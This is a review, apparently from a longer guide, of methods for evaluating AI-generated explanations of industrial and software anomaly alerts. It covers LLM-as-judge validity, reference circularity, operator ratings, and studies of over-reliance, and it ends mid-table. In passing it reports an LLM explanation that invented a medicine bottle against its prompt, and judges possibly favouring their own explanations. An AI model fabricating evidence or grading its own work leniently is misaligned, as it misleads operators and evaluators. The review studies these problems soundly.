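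The prepared explanations may also have made the task too easy. The correct ones are short, fixed templates, while the incorrect ones are deliberately wordy and hedged, so a judge could separate many of them by style. Qwen was a better judge than Gemma-4, but when the models had to find every anomaly in a series, its F1 score was only 0.53, compared with 0.88 for Gemma-4. Qwen may have relied on style when judging, but the gap doesn't prove it, because checking a stated position is easier than searching a whole series. Running the judges again without the data would help show whether they relied on style.

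Some of the partly correct explanations, however, are almost impossible to label as intended. The program picks each numerical error at random between −15 and +15 percent, so about one number in 15 is off by less than 1 percent. A judge that accepts such a number is marked wrong for a reasonable decision.

These results show that a developer can't assume a model is a competent judge just because it returns plausible labels. But they are weak evidence about the best current judges, because three of the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024. The newer judges in *AnomalyJev* came close to expert ratings when they had the experts' criteria.

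### Grading against a reference

Many judges compare an explanation with a reference text. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on anomalies in smart homes, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. They created each anomaly by editing normal records, so they knew its cause, and they kept a manually written explanation of it. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how closely a model's explanation matched this text, and explanations rated 4 or higher counted as valid.

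On 100 anomalies visible in a single snapshot of the home, 74 percent of Gemini 3's explanations and 72 percent of Gemini 2.5's were valid, a difference too small to rank the two models. Anomalies that developed over time were harder to explain, and the best model's average rating was only 3.19.

These references are more trustworthy than most because the anomalies were planted, but an explanation that resembles the true cause can still be wrong in other ways. Zou and colleagues also had a program compare the devices each model listed as causes with the ones responsible. The score is the number of devices on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. An answer that correctly lists the heater and the air conditioner but wrongly adds a lamp and a humidifier scores 2/4, or 0.5, though a judge could easily pass it for naming the right conflict. Gemini 3's average across all the snapshot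 anomalies was 0.49.

GPT-5-mini was also one of the 13 models under test, so it graded its own explanations as well as those of the other 12. The main results don't compare its ratings with human ratings.

Reference answers are riskier when a language model writes them. In *AXIS*, a program planted anomalies in artificial series, one language model wrote questions about them, and another wrote the reference answers. Lan and colleagues trained their own explainer on answers produced this way. Gemini 2.5 then graded the responses of that explainer and other systems against more such answers. It saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the series.

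This arrangement can become circular. If the model that writes the references misinterprets a pattern, the explainer learns the same mistake, and the judge scores it highly for matching the reference while marking down a system that interprets the pattern correctly. The explainer also has an advantage in style, because it was trained on the kind of text that the judge treats as ideal.

One published example in *AXIS* contains a mistake, even though the writer had a description of the planted anomaly, which should have prevented many gross errors. The expected answer describes "five elevated values" of 2.26, 2.05, 2.05, 2.05 and 0.71, above a baseline of around 0.7, but the last value is at the baseline. A response that correctly counted four elevated values would disagree with the expected answer.

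The prompt also told the judge to ignore errors in position. In one case, the trained explainer reported a brief increase "at steps 6 and 7" but listed three values for those two steps, and still received a perfect 5.00. A competing system placed the two high values at steps 6 and 8 and received 4.30, though it may have lost marks for calling them anomalies. Ignoring position may be acceptable when testing general descriptions, but in an alert it would hide errors about when something happened.

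Human experts also ranked the trained explainer first. They had an advantage over the judge because they could see a plot of the series, but their questionnaire also included the expected answer. Their agreement with the judge is therefore weaker evidence than if they had diagnosed the series themselves.

In *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models*, Herrmann, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) measured how good such references are. They had GPT-4 extract the root cause from the engineers' discussion and the final resolution in support tickets for industrial robots. Ten experts then reviewed some of the tickets. They judged the extracted cause correct or possibly correct in only 49 percent of their 53 assessments.

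A judge's scores for individual diagnoses had a correlation of 0.20 with the experts' scores. Where the experts accepted the reference, the correlation rose to 0.34, about the same as the 0.32 between one expert and another. The low overall correlation was therefore partly due to problems with the references. The judge agreed better with the experts on average scores, so Herrmann and colleagues recommend using it to compare models but advise against relying on it for single cases.

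Their main result may also be partly circular. The judge gave a small model trained on the extracted causes an average of 3.27 out of 10, and gave GPT-4, which had no such training, 2.52. Some of that advantage could come from learning to reproduce doubtful references. The experts rated only the four best models, which didn't include GPT-4.

### High agreement can mean very little

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) compared language model judges with people on explanations of software failures. Twelve participants, mostly graduate students, read a short description of the true cause and marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. Three language models marked the same explanations. The table shows averages across the three models.

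| Criterion | People's marks that were passes | Judges' marks that were passes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Explains the causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Gives concrete next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

On all four criteria in the study by Porbeck and colleagues, a judge that passed every explanation would agree with people more often than the language-model judges did on average. Its agreement would equal the share of explanations that people passed, which was 91.0, 78.1, 90.3 and 58.3 percent. One of the judges, Grok-4.1-fast, did pass every explanation on next steps, and its 90.3 percent agreement was the highest of any judge on that criterion. Porbeck and colleagues still call the judges a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria.

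The published figures imply a kappa between about −0.02 and 0.16 for every combination of judge and criterion, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also imply that no explanation was failed by a majority of participants on any of the first three criteria. Without clearly bad explanations, the study couldn't show whether the judges would catch them.

GPT-5-mini wrote all 24 explanations and was also one of the three judges. It did not obviously favour its own explanations, since it passed fewer than either of the other judges on every criterion.

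Better evidence for the judges comes from another part of the study, in which language models used the explanations to repair the faulty programs. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89.1 percent of repairs passed the test when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34.1 percent when it scored in the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, 50 percent passed. The scores, which also included two mechanical checks, evidently carried some information. However, there were only 12 bugs, and part of the gap may exist because some bugs are easier both to explain and to repair.

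### Which expert should the judge agree with?

A language model's grades can be compared with people's only if the people agree on what a good explanation is. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied 12 past incidents involving driverless mining trucks. Their system produced a timeline of events and three possible causes for each incident. Two engineers and two language models rated the timelines and causes against the known repair. A cause was acceptable if it scored at least 4 out of 5, meaning that an engineer who followed it would make the repair in the right place.

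| Rater | Incidents with an acceptable cause | Timelines that narrowed the search |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Expert 2 | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Claude accepted a cause in the same nine incidents as Expert 1. If it had chosen nine incidents at random, the chance of a perfect match would have been 1 in 220. How well Claude graded depends on which expert was right, because by Expert 2's grades it passed five incidents too many. Claude had also written the causes it was grading, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, accepted causes in almost as few incidents as Expert 2. Seegers and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that Claude favoured its own work.

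In three incidents, the system pointed to a file or module that the repair had changed but gave the wrong mechanism. Both judges and both experts rejected its causes in all three, so the correct location didn't mislead the judges.

Despite the agreement about incidents, Claude gave the same mark as Expert 1 for only 28 percent of individual causes. Claude's agreement with each expert on how cluttered the timelines were was well below chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.51 and −0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A judge that is good at grading one criterion may be useless for another, even on the same incident.

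### What to validate before using the scores

The first requirement is agreement with experts on the same kind of alert. Results from smart homes or mining trucks don't show how a judge will perform on a cooling plant. The sample needs plenty of wrong explanations, at least two experts who know the true causes, and a comparison with a judge that passes everything. The most informative figures are the share of good explanations that the judge passes, $t$, and the share of bad ones that it passes, $f$. If the judge passes a share $p$ of a new batch, the estimated share of good explanations is

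$$g=\frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of good explanations and 60 percent of bad ones. If it then passes 88 percent of a batch, only about 80 percent of the batch is likely to be good. If the judge passes good and bad explanations at the same rate, this share can't be calculated, because the judge's marks contain no information about quality. Both rates can change with a new type of fault or a new explainer, so developers need to measure them again.

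The second requirement is that the judge give lower scores to explanations with seeded errors, which developers can check with the test described earlier for composite indices. They should write the correct and altered versions in the same style, so that the judge can't rely on wordiness or hedging as it could in *TSQueryBench*. They should also run the judge once without the readings. If it marks down explanations with a false temperature as often as it did with the readings, it is responding to something other than the data.

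Finally, the judge and its references should be independent of the explainer. Using a different model as the judge helps, but it doesn't measure favouritism. To measure that, two models can each explain the same alerts and grade both sets of explanations. Suppose model P gives its own explanations an average of 4.2 and model Q's 3.6, while Q gives both sets 3.9. P's explanations lead by 0.6 points under one judge and tie under the other, so at least one of the judges is probably favouring its own explanations.

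Two models from different companies can share a misconception, such as that a drop in coolant flow usually means a leak. They would then agree with each other and with any reference explanation that either of them wrote. If someone deliberately blocks a strainer to cause the drop, the known cause provides a reference that doesn't depend on either model.

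## What do operators' own ratings tell us?

Developers can ask the operators who will use the explanations to rate them, instead of relying on a language model's grades. Operators know the plant, and a questionnaire takes only minutes. The value of their answers depends on what they could see and what they were asked.

### Five operators at Boxberg

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard they built for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power plant in Germany. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, which flags readings it can't reproduce well. For each anomaly, the dashboard showed similar past anomalies, related alarms, a ring chart of each sensor's contribution to the anomaly score, and a sensor's actual trend next to the expected one.

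In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to operators on a training day and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The operators' experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. They rated each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). All five gave their highest rating to the chart of sensor contributions, which would help them decide where to send a colleague to find the fault.

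None of them rated a written explanation. Dix and colleagues added a short text summary after the interviews, in response to a suggestion made during them. The summary is a template filled in by fixed rules, which label an anomaly score "very high" if it is above the 75th percentile. A quarter of the scores used to set that threshold therefore count as "very high". Operators might think that is too many, but the interviews took place too early to find out.

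The developers learned things about the work from the interviews that a computed score would not have shown them. Dix and colleagues had doubted that a list of related alarms would help, because the control system already displays every alarm, but the operators explained that they lose time searching for the relevant ones. The operators also said that comparing a reading with its normal limits takes many manual steps, that new field operators can't easily read the equipment codes on the chart, and that the control room's screens are already quite full.

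The ratings can't show whether the chart leads operators to the right fault, because participants weren't asked to diagnose a fault with it. In the cooling loop, flow would account for 88 percent of the score in a chart of the blocked strainer, and for all of it if the flow meter were stuck at 88 L/min. An operator would have much the same reason to call either chart helpful, although the strainer needs attention in the first case and the flow meter in the second.

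All five operators found the dashboard very helpful. But with only five, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of operators who would agree would run from 57 to 100 percent even if they had been a random sample. They also gave their opinions to the people who had built the dashboard, which may have made them more polite.

### Satisfaction with empty explanations

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no information. An example for the cooling loop would be "The alert went off because the readings were abnormal." Shymanski and colleagues tested whether satisfaction ratings differ between placebic and informative explanations.

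They split 189 people into three equal groups and asked them to choose the best age for people in made-up cases to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also got an informative explanation, for instance that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another got a placebic one, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring in the most money in the long run. The third group got no explanation. Everyone then took a test of ten more cases without explanations.

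| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| Informative explanations | 2.52 |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.05 |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025), but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. An earlier experiment by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), also found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two kinds of explanation.

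The benefit of informative explanations over no explanations is less certain. The difference in errors was not significant (p = .0733), although the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = .0362). The bonus fell with each year of error and was zero for errors of four years or more, so it did not reflect how large those errors were.

The wording of the questions may partly explain the satisfaction result. The satisfaction score averaged three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent or working with it, which people can do without learning anything from it. A separate set of statements asked whether the explanations had helped, and the results on those were too inconclusive to show either that the groups differed or that they were equal. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make fewer errors on the test (correlation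 −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to test error (−0.07). But participants filled in the questionnaire after a test that had shown them their errors, so doing well may have improved their opinion of the explanations.

The participants were lay people who knew little about pensions. A veteran operator might immediately recognise an uninformative explanation about a pump, and Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that experts' ratings may be more reliable. The experiment shows that satisfied readers may have learned nothing, but because the placebic explanations were true, it doesn't test whether readers would notice a false one.

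### Preferring the explanation that catches fewer errors

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the usual source for the claim that preferences and simplified tasks can be misleading. The researchers showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

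In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both types of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred in the real task | 37% | 63% |
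| Correct in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The simplified task would not have shown this difference in catching mistakes, because people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both types of explanation.

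The preferred explanations did little harm overall, because the AI was usually right. Weighted by how often it was right and wrong, accuracy was about 74 percent with similar meals and 73 percent with ingredient lists. The advantage of similar meals grows with the AI's error rate $e$. From the figures in the table, it is

$$0.15e-0.03(1-e)=0.18e-0.03,$$

which is positive when the AI is wrong more than one time in six. If half of all recommendations were wrong, the advantage would be 6 percentage points. A preference that makes little difference with a reliable detector could therefore matter in a plant with many false alarms. This calculation takes the averages at face value, although the 3-point difference when the AI was right was not significant.

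In this experiment, people who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than those who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they were also more accurate (74 against 68 percent). But ratings were not higher for the type of explanation that helped people catch more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the participants were not trained users of a real system, and each saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation.

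Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. An interview could have the same effect. The operators at Boxberg considered each chart because someone was asking about it, but during a real disturbance they might not look at it.

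### Feeling that one understands

Some studies still measure only what people think of an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to see what influenced a model's predictions. Everyone saw each chart once without an explanation and once with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the explanation, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

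The study didn't test whether participants read the charts correctly or could recognise a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks where the stakes are high. Similarly, most users of the log chatbot described earlier found its explanations helpful, but nobody tested whether the reasons were correct.

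The largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, was for a heat map of a suspected defect on a circuit board. The text described where to look and what the colours meant, and cited an earlier study in which such heat maps had raised the share of defects that inspectors found from 82 to 93 percent. The researchers had prompted the model to include such improvements. Some participants may have trusted the prediction more because of that track record, rather than because they understood the heat map better.

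The choice of cases shown to people can also inflate ratings. Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, studied programs that infer what someone is doing at home from sensor data. In two surveys with a total of 247 lay people, explanations written by a language model got higher ratings than sentences produced by fixed rules from the same sensor events. But the surveys included only cases in which the program had identified the activity correctly.

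In one example from Fiori and colleagues, the program misclassified a person watching television as taking medicine. The rule-based explanation cited repeated hand gestures and the person's presence in the dining room. The language model's explanation added that the movements suggested the handling of "a medicine bottle or a pill", although no sensor had detected either. Its prompt included an instruction not to add inferences that the data didn't support.

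Fiori and colleagues think the language model's texts scored well partly because they linked the sensor events to the activity convincingly. Such links also make a wrong conclusion sound right. A survey that included both right and wrong conclusions and showed people the sensor events could have measured whether they noticed the errors.

### When the best-rated explanations work best

High ratings and good decisions sometimes go together. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. All of them saw an AI's answers, which were right for six of the ten questions. Three of the four groups also saw something to help them judge each answer. The last three columns give average ratings out of 5.

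| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | AI errors corrected | Understanding | Clarity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% | – | – | – |

The language model's explanations had the highest ratings and led to the most correct answers. Ratings for understanding put all three kinds of help in the same order as accuracy. Trust ratings matched accuracy less well. Students trusted the probabilities more than the experts' explanations but gave fewer correct answers with the probabilities, although the differences in trust were not significant. Students with the best explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

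The agreement may arise because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. An operator can check a claim about flow by looking at the display, but can't see inside the strainer. If so, ratings should be more trustworthy when readers can verify an explanation's claims on the spot. Cohen and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the questions and the explanations are both verbal arguments. Their experiments can't separate these possibilities, and each group had only 20 students.

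The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 students answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. The explanation left it almost unchanged at 48.8 percent, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

Another recent study found that the explanations people preferred weren't the most effective. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, gave 204 people an AI's reasoning either as text or as a diagram of the same argument. On verbal problems, the diagrams helped people match their trust to whether the AI was right, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual problems, people found the diagrams more engaging and helpful, even though the diagrams made them worse at matching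 their trust.

Together, these studies show that the relation between ratings and decisions changes with the task, not that people prefer bad explanations. A developer therefore can't assume that the relation found in an experiment on law questions or meals holds in a particular control room. To find out whether ratings predict good decisions there, the developer has to measure the decisions, which ratings were supposed to make unnecessary.

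### Asking people about what they know

Experts' ratings can be evidence that an explanation is true if the experts know the actual cause. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 Microsoft engineers about cloud failures they had resolved themselves. The engineers rated the causes suggested by several early language models, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for correctness and readability.

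Two of the models, RoBERTa and Davinci (a version of GPT-3), both averaged 3.56 for readability, but for correctness Davinci scored 2.88 and RoBERTa only 1.56. RoBERTa produced just 160 different suggestions for 2,621 incidents, so it was mostly repeating stock sentences, which can be readable without being correct. A single rating of overall quality could have hidden this difference.

The comparison favours Davinci somewhat, because the engineers rated the best of its five suggestions but had only one from RoBERTa. Ahmed and colleagues also defined correctness by whether a suggestion was helpful and relevant compared with the actual cause, which is a looser standard than whether it was true. Engineers also forget the causes of incidents, and some couldn't remember theirs clearly even though the researchers chose incidents from the previous two months.

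An operator reading a live alert usually doesn't know the cause yet, so a rating of the explanation's correctness would be a guess. Operators do know whether a sensor name is unclear, whether the message arrived while they were busy, and why they stopped reading such messages, so their answers to those questions are direct evidence. A few interviews can be enough to uncover a serious problem. One of the Microsoft engineers' main worries was that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation take longer. A developer should take this worry seriously because it might lead engineers to ignore the tool, but only measuring how they work with it can show whether the delay occurs (see the next section).

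The dashboard at Boxberg let operators confirm or reject each anomaly, and the developers planned to use the answers to retrain the detector. The operators feared that a "chronic dissenter" might reject everything, and that the detector would then stop showing real anomalies. One safeguard would be to investigate rejections before using them as training data. If an operator rejected the 14:05 alert in the cooling loop, for example, someone would open the strainer to check.

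## How can usefulness to an operator be measured?

To measure whether an explanation improves operators' decisions, researchers need alerts with known causes, some operators who see the explanation and some who don't, and a record of what everyone decides. They need the second group because an operator who finds 80 percent of faults with an explanation might have found just as many from the alert alone.

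### What to record

The table lists the main outcomes and applies them to the cooling loop.

| Outcome | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Share of alerts whose true cause the operator names | Names the blocked strainer |
| Correct action | Share of alerts that get the right response | Inspects the strainer |
| Missed fault | Share of real faults that the operator dismisses | Ignores the 14:05 alert |
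| Needless intervention | Share of false alarms that lead to action on the plant | Dismantles a working pump because the flow meter has stuck |
| Time | From the alert to the correct action | Minutes until someone opens the strainer |
| Workload | Ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among others | Finds the event hard to keep up with |
| Situation awareness | Answers to questions about the plant during the task | Knows that flow is low and that temperature may rise next |

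Diagnosis and action need separate scores because one can be right without the other. For example, an operator might wrongly suspect a half-closed suction valve, go to check it and find the actual fault, a clogged strainer.

Missed faults and needless interventions also need separate counts, especially when real faults are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a large computer security operation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. An analyst who dismissed every alert there would be right about 99.99 percent of them and miss every attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security staff and found that as they delegate more to language models, their concern shifts from false alarms to attacks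 that people miss through over-reliance.

Response time should be measured until the operator takes the correct action, because an operator who opens the wrong machine after 30 seconds has responded quickly without solving the problem. Operators who never take the correct action should stay in the analysis as unresolved cases. A lower workload doesn't always mean that an explanation helped, since people may find a task easier when they have stopped following what the plant is doing. Measuring situation awareness helps to detect this.

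### Splitting accuracy by whether the advice was right

An explanation usually advises the operator to believe a cause or take an action. Two rates describe how people respond:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}.$$

Overall accuracy combines cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong. If the advice is usually right, a good average can hide the harm from wrong advice, such as the justifications of wrong actions in the grid-demand audit.

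Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both sides. They gave 308 US adults hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious language model, and half of these answers were right. Participants saw some answers alone and others with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

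| Shown with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When people saw no sources, adding an explanation lowered under-reliance from 32.8 to 21.8 percent and raised over-reliance from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. People agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, explanations also made them more confident and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3 to 27.6 percent. An operator who reacted the same way would be less likely to check the temperature display before walking to the fans.

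Participants often missed even obvious errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would put about half of the continent's people in Brazil. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

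These rates don't show how participants would have done without any advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) counts people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better on their own. Measuring this requires a comparison group that sees only the alert. Suppose 15 percent of that group wrongly blame the fan, and 40 percent of another group do so after reading an explanation that names the fan as the cause. The explanation would then account for 25 of the 40 percentage points.

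### How often must the advice be right?

Explanations that help with right advice and hurt with wrong advice are worth showing only if the advice is right often enough. Let $G$ be the gain in accuracy when the advice is right, $L$ the loss when it is wrong, and $p$ the share of advice that is right. The average effect is $pG-(1-p)L$, which is zero when

$$p=\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the gain without sources was $78.2-67.2=11.0$ points and the loss was $21.8-17.2=4.6$ points, so the break-even accuracy is

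$$\frac{4.6}{11.0+4.6}\approx 0.29.$$

By this calculation, explanations improve the average decision if the model is right more than 29 percent of the time. That sounds undemanding, but it treats all errors as equally bad. If an error after wrong advice costs $k$ times as much as an error after right advice, the formula becomes

$$p=\frac{kL}{G+kL}.$$

| Relative cost of an error after wrong advice ($k$) | Break-even accuracy |
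|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 81% |

The first row might describe an explainer whose mistakes send someone to inspect a strainer that is already clean. The last row might describe one that sometimes labels a real fault harmless, and a pump runs dry as a result.

The 29 percent is also imprecise. Each percentage in the results is based on 308 answers, and the 95 percent range for the loss runs from about −2 to 11 points. If the loss were 11 points, the break-even accuracy would be about 50 percent. The participants were lay people, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so a plant would have to measure its own gain and loss.

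When links to sources were available, explanations added 6.5 points if the AI's answer was right and subtracted 8.7 if it was wrong, for a break-even accuracy of 57 percent. The difference from the 29 percent without sources may be chance, since Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that sources changed the effect of explanations on right and wrong answers.

Sources alone improved average accuracy whether the model was right or wrong, so they had no break-even point. 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, so the benefit when the model was wrong might have been larger if more people had. For an alert, the equivalent could be a link from each claim to the recorded trend of the sensor it mentions. If operators resemble these participants, many will not open the link, so showing the trend beside the text may work better.

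### A factory test with identical AI scores

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested people at their own job, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had no special knowledge of the questions. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for defects such as missing components. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. One of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heat map marking where the AI suspected a defect. Because both groups saw the same scores and were assigned at random, any systematic difference in performance came from the heat maps.

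| Measure | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Defective products found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Average time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on defective products and the accuracy on faultless ones. The figures therefore imply that workers wrongly rejected about 4.8 percent of faultless products without heat maps and 0.4 percent with them. Workers also missed fewer defects with heat maps, and the difference in time was not significant.

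Over-reliance fell from 13.6 to 3.1 percent and under-reliance from 6.5 to 1.4 percent, so the heat maps helped whether the AI was right or wrong. The AI would have scored 95.6 percent by itself. Workers without heat maps did worse than that on average, but 73.1 percent of those with heat maps did better.

This is strong evidence that an explanation can improve experts' decisions, although the 9,600 judgements came from only about 48 people on one shift. It doesn't show that text would have the same effect. A heat map directs a worker to a spot on the image, which they can compare with the faultless product to see whether a component is missing, but an operator who reads that a strainer is blocked can't see the strainer from the control room.

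A second experiment by the same researchers suggests that ease of checking matters. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with the same AI scores for everyone. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but radiologists identified 90.4 percent of diseased patients with or without them. The improvement came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from about 32 to 23 percent of healthy patients.

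Radiologists with heat maps followed right predictions more often (82.1 against 72.4 percent) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8 against 57.7 percent). Taken at face value, those figures give a break-even accuracy of

$$\frac{6.9}{9.7+6.9}\approx 0.42.$$

The factory heat maps had no such threshold, possibly because a highlighted shadow on an X-ray can look suspicious even to an expert, while a component is either on the circuit board or missing.

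### Faster responses in a simulated control room

Operators responding to alarms have to act on a changing process rather than judge a fixed image. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, formed four equal groups. The first group had basic displays, the second also had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, and the third had on-screen procedures as well. The fourth had all of these and an AI assistant that detected faults early, described their possible consequences and listed recovery steps.

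Comparing the last two groups isolates the assistant's effect. In one scenario, a controller failed and participants had to regulate the pressure in a methanol tank by hand. In another, the tank's nitrogen supply failed and they had to switch to a slow backup. The group with the assistant reacted and recovered significantly faster in both. In the hardest scenario, participants faced a flood of alarms while trying to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The only significant difference there was that the assisted group acknowledged more alarms. Because the comparison involved 34 statistical tests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

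The assistant did not significantly reduce the error rate in any scenario, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful reduction. With 21 people analyzed per group and one outcome each, a test would detect a rise in success from 70 to 80 percent only about 12 percent of the time. Differences in speed are easier to detect because every participant contributes a time, not just a success or failure.

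How the outcomes were defined also affects what the results mean. Amazu and colleagues report better "overall performance" with the assistant in the two simpler scenarios, but they defined it by ranking participants' recovery times, so this result largely repeats the finding about speed. "Response time" also changes meaning between scenarios. In the alarm flood, it is how long participants kept the reactor from overheating, so a longer time is better.

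The simplest addition, an alarm filter, produced the only significant reduction in errors. In the alarm flood, the group with the filter made fewer errors than the group with basic displays (p = 0.034). That result also comes from one of many tests, but a plant might reasonably try filtering its alarms before adding explanations.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, looked more closely at how the assistant affected people's attention. They used the same simulator and scenarios with 47 participants, so this isn't independent evidence. People with the assistant responded faster and reported a lower workload, but the final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with the assistant concentrated more on its suggestions than on the written procedures, and they also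 scored lower for situation awareness. This could leave an operator poorly prepared to take over when the suggestions are wrong, though it might not matter while they are right.

Neither study isolates the effect of an explanation, because the assistant gave a diagnosis, a warning and instructions together. A participant could have recovered faster by following the instructions without reading the explanation. The students also lacked the experience of regular operators, who might need less help with simple faults.

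### Security analysts and explanation styles

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of explaining an alert, including text. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. They had an AI recommendation to help them decide whether each alert was a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

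| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
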